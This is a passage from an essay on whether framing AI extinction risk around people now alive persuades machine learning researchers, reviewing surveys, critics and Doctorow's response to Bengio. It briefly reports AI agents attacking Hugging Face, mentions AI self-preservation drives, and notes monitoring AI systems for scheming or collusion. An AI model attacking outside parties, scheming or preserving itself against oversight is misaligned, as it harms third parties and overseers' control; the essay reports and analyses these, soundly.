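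Another reader worried that the test assumed the arguments were correct and only their presentation needed work, when researchers who knew the technology well might have good reasons for their different priorities. Gates replied that the earlier interviews had asked researchers for their reasons. The worry applies to the whole effort to find a better message, because if the arguments are wrong, making them more persuasive does harm.

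### Field's before-and-after survey

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) came closer to measuring persuasion. Field emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning or AI safety and received 111 replies, about two thirds of them from academic researchers. Participants rated their agreement with nine statements, read a short passage, and rated the statements again.

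The survey software assigned each person one of four passages at random. Three were Stuart Russell's piece from Gates and Burns's test, a well-known warning about technology by the computer scientist Bill Joy, and a vivid account of the near future by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, for comparison, was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention extinction.

After reading, participants became slightly more concerned on average, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Only 87 people reached this part of the survey, about 22 for each passage, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. A longer conversation may do more. Five or six months after Gates's 2022 interviews, 51% reported a lasting effect on their beliefs, although some of them may have become less worried.

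Field found that participants' opinions tended to fall into two groups. Some saw AI as a tool that people can control, and tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that others exaggerate the risk of catastrophe. Others saw AI as an agent that might develop a drive to preserve itself. Still, 77% of participants agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If every participant rated both statements, at least a fifth agreed with both.

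Field suggested that much of the scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. For example, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all have reasons to seek things such as self-preservation. People who knew the idea better were less likely to think that others overstate the risk. But the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion. The influence could also run the other way, since people who worry about AI are more likely to read about it.

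Field took the statements from the most common objections in 42 of Gates's interviews. Most are about whether advanced AI is near, whether it will have its own goals and whether people can switch it off. None is about multiplying a tiny probability by a vast payoff. As noted earlier, Gates's questions didn't invite that objection, but its absence is still some evidence that the near-term framing answers an objection most researchers weren't making.

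Neither test included a question about Pascal's mugging, and no study appears to have measured how common the objection was before and after researchers heard an argument based on the danger to people now alive.

### What the critics did next

Barak's later career could look like a change of mind. He now works on OpenAI's alignment team and teaches at Harvard, where in autumn 2025 he taught a graduate course on AI safety, *CS 2881R* (2025).

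In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), he predicted that AI would reach human-level technical abilities within two to four years, though its economic effects would take longer. He argued that market pressure would not make AI safe in time. Commercial aviation took 50 years to cut its death rate by a factor of about 100, and he didn't think there would be nearly that much time to make AI safe. He also doubted that researchers could wait for an AI scientist to solve the problem, because by then companies would already be using powerful systems throughout the economy.

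By March 2026, Barak thought that more capable AI systems were also better aligned, but that alignment was improving too slowly for the rising stakes (*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*). He was encouraged that the systems showed little sign of scheming or colluding, which meant developers could use some to monitor others. He was most worried that governments were not preparing for AI, though he considered a pause impractical. He still did not think disaster was certain, and his July essay *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) opens by saying that AI may quite possibly bring a golden age.

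None of this contradicts *Why I am not a longtermist*. In 2022 Barak had already said that people should act on a convincing near-term danger and look for problems whose solutions they can test. In *Six Thoughts*, he doubts that safety methods will work on future systems if they show no sign of working on current ones. He says his views on safety depend on how fast he expects AI to progress, which depends more on the technology than on how anyone words the argument. He also says humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence, a claim many of his new colleagues in the field would dispute.

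Narayanan and Kapoor remained sceptical. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compared AI to electricity and the internet, expected its effects to spread over decades and argued that people can keep control of it without drastic policies. Advocates of reducing AI risk can't answer this by leaving out future generations, because anyone who accepts the forecast has little reason to expect AI to kill people now alive. The near-term argument gives such a person less reason to worry than the longtermist one does.

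### Doctorow's side-bet

The comparison with Pascal was still being made in *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers* (Doctorow 2026), which Cory Doctorow wrote after appearing with Bengio at a public event in Montreal. Doctorow is a technology critic and writer, not a machine learning researcher, and he doesn't think current methods will lead to intelligence. According to Doctorow, Bengio said several times that the mere possibility of superhuman AI doing terrible harm made it wildly irresponsible not to take precautions. Doctorow thought this was Pascal's wager, although nothing in his account of Bengio's argument concerns people who don't yet exist.

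His main objection was that nobody could ever know they had lost the bet. By his count, people had already spent more than $1.4 trillion trying to create superintelligence. If another two or three trillion didn't produce it, the enthusiasts could always ask for more, perhaps until they had surrounded the Sun with solar panels. This is a fair objection for investors to raise, but Bengio was asking for precautions, and people who share his worry would have less to guard against if companies stopped trying to build superintelligence.

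Doctorow, who regards large corporations as artificial life forms that have already escaped human control, then offered a bet of his own. Bengio's organisation, LawZero, aims to develop safe AI as an international public good that anyone can inspect. Doctorow wants public software of the same kind now, to replace American platforms that he says the US president could order companies to switch off, and he proposed that people worried about superintelligence help build it. If this defeated the corporations, there might be nobody left who could create a dangerous AI, and if the danger remained, he would help fight it next.

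Like Barak's advice to work on testable problems, the offer is attractive because the work would be useful even if superintelligence never arrived. But the two projects only partly overlap. A public replacement for a phone's operating system would not show whether an advanced AI was deceiving the people testing it. And someone who expects advanced AI within a few years can't wait until the corporations have lost.

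Bengio had answered the comparison with Pascal in 2024, but Doctorow made it again because he heard someone demand action over a possibility he found incredible. Khlaaf, who does have a technical background, had a similar complaint. An argument based on the danger to people now alive doesn't answer either objection unless it comes with evidence that the danger is real.

### A better message or better AI?

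Judging by the AI Impacts surveys, researchers became more worried in the years after Nanda and Alexander made their proposals. The median estimate doubled between 2023 and 2024. The near-term framing can't directly explain this increase, because it concerns why the danger matters, while the surveys measured how likely researchers thought the danger was. The framing could have contributed indirectly. Someone who had dismissed the subject because of Bostrom's numbers might have examined the evidence for the first time after hearing a simpler case, but nobody has tested this.

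Improvements in AI are a more plausible cause. Field notes that the release of ChatGPT significantly changed researchers' views of progress towards human-level AI. Prominent colleagues may also have influenced them. In 2023, Hinton and Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, began warning the public about extinction, and participants in Gates and Burns's test had said they wanted to hear from AI researchers. But Hinton and Bengio were also reacting to better AI, so their influence is hard to separate from that of the technology.

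In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. The attack gave sceptical researchers some of the empirical evidence they had asked for, though not about extinction itself. The letter's signatories were self-selected and worked at the companies concerned, so we can't infer from it what researchers in general believe. The latest AI Impacts survey took place more than a year and a half before the attack and the letter, so it could not measure their effect.

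An experiment could measure how much the framing matters. Researchers would first say whether they support more spending on AI safety and, if not, why not. Half would then read a case that counts only people now alive, while the others would read the same case with Bostrom's 10⁵² future lives added. If more of the first group changed their minds and fewer objected to tiny probabilities, that would suggest the framing helped persuade them. If as many researchers took part as answered the latest AI Impacts survey, about a thousand would read each version, compared with about 22 for each of Field's passages.
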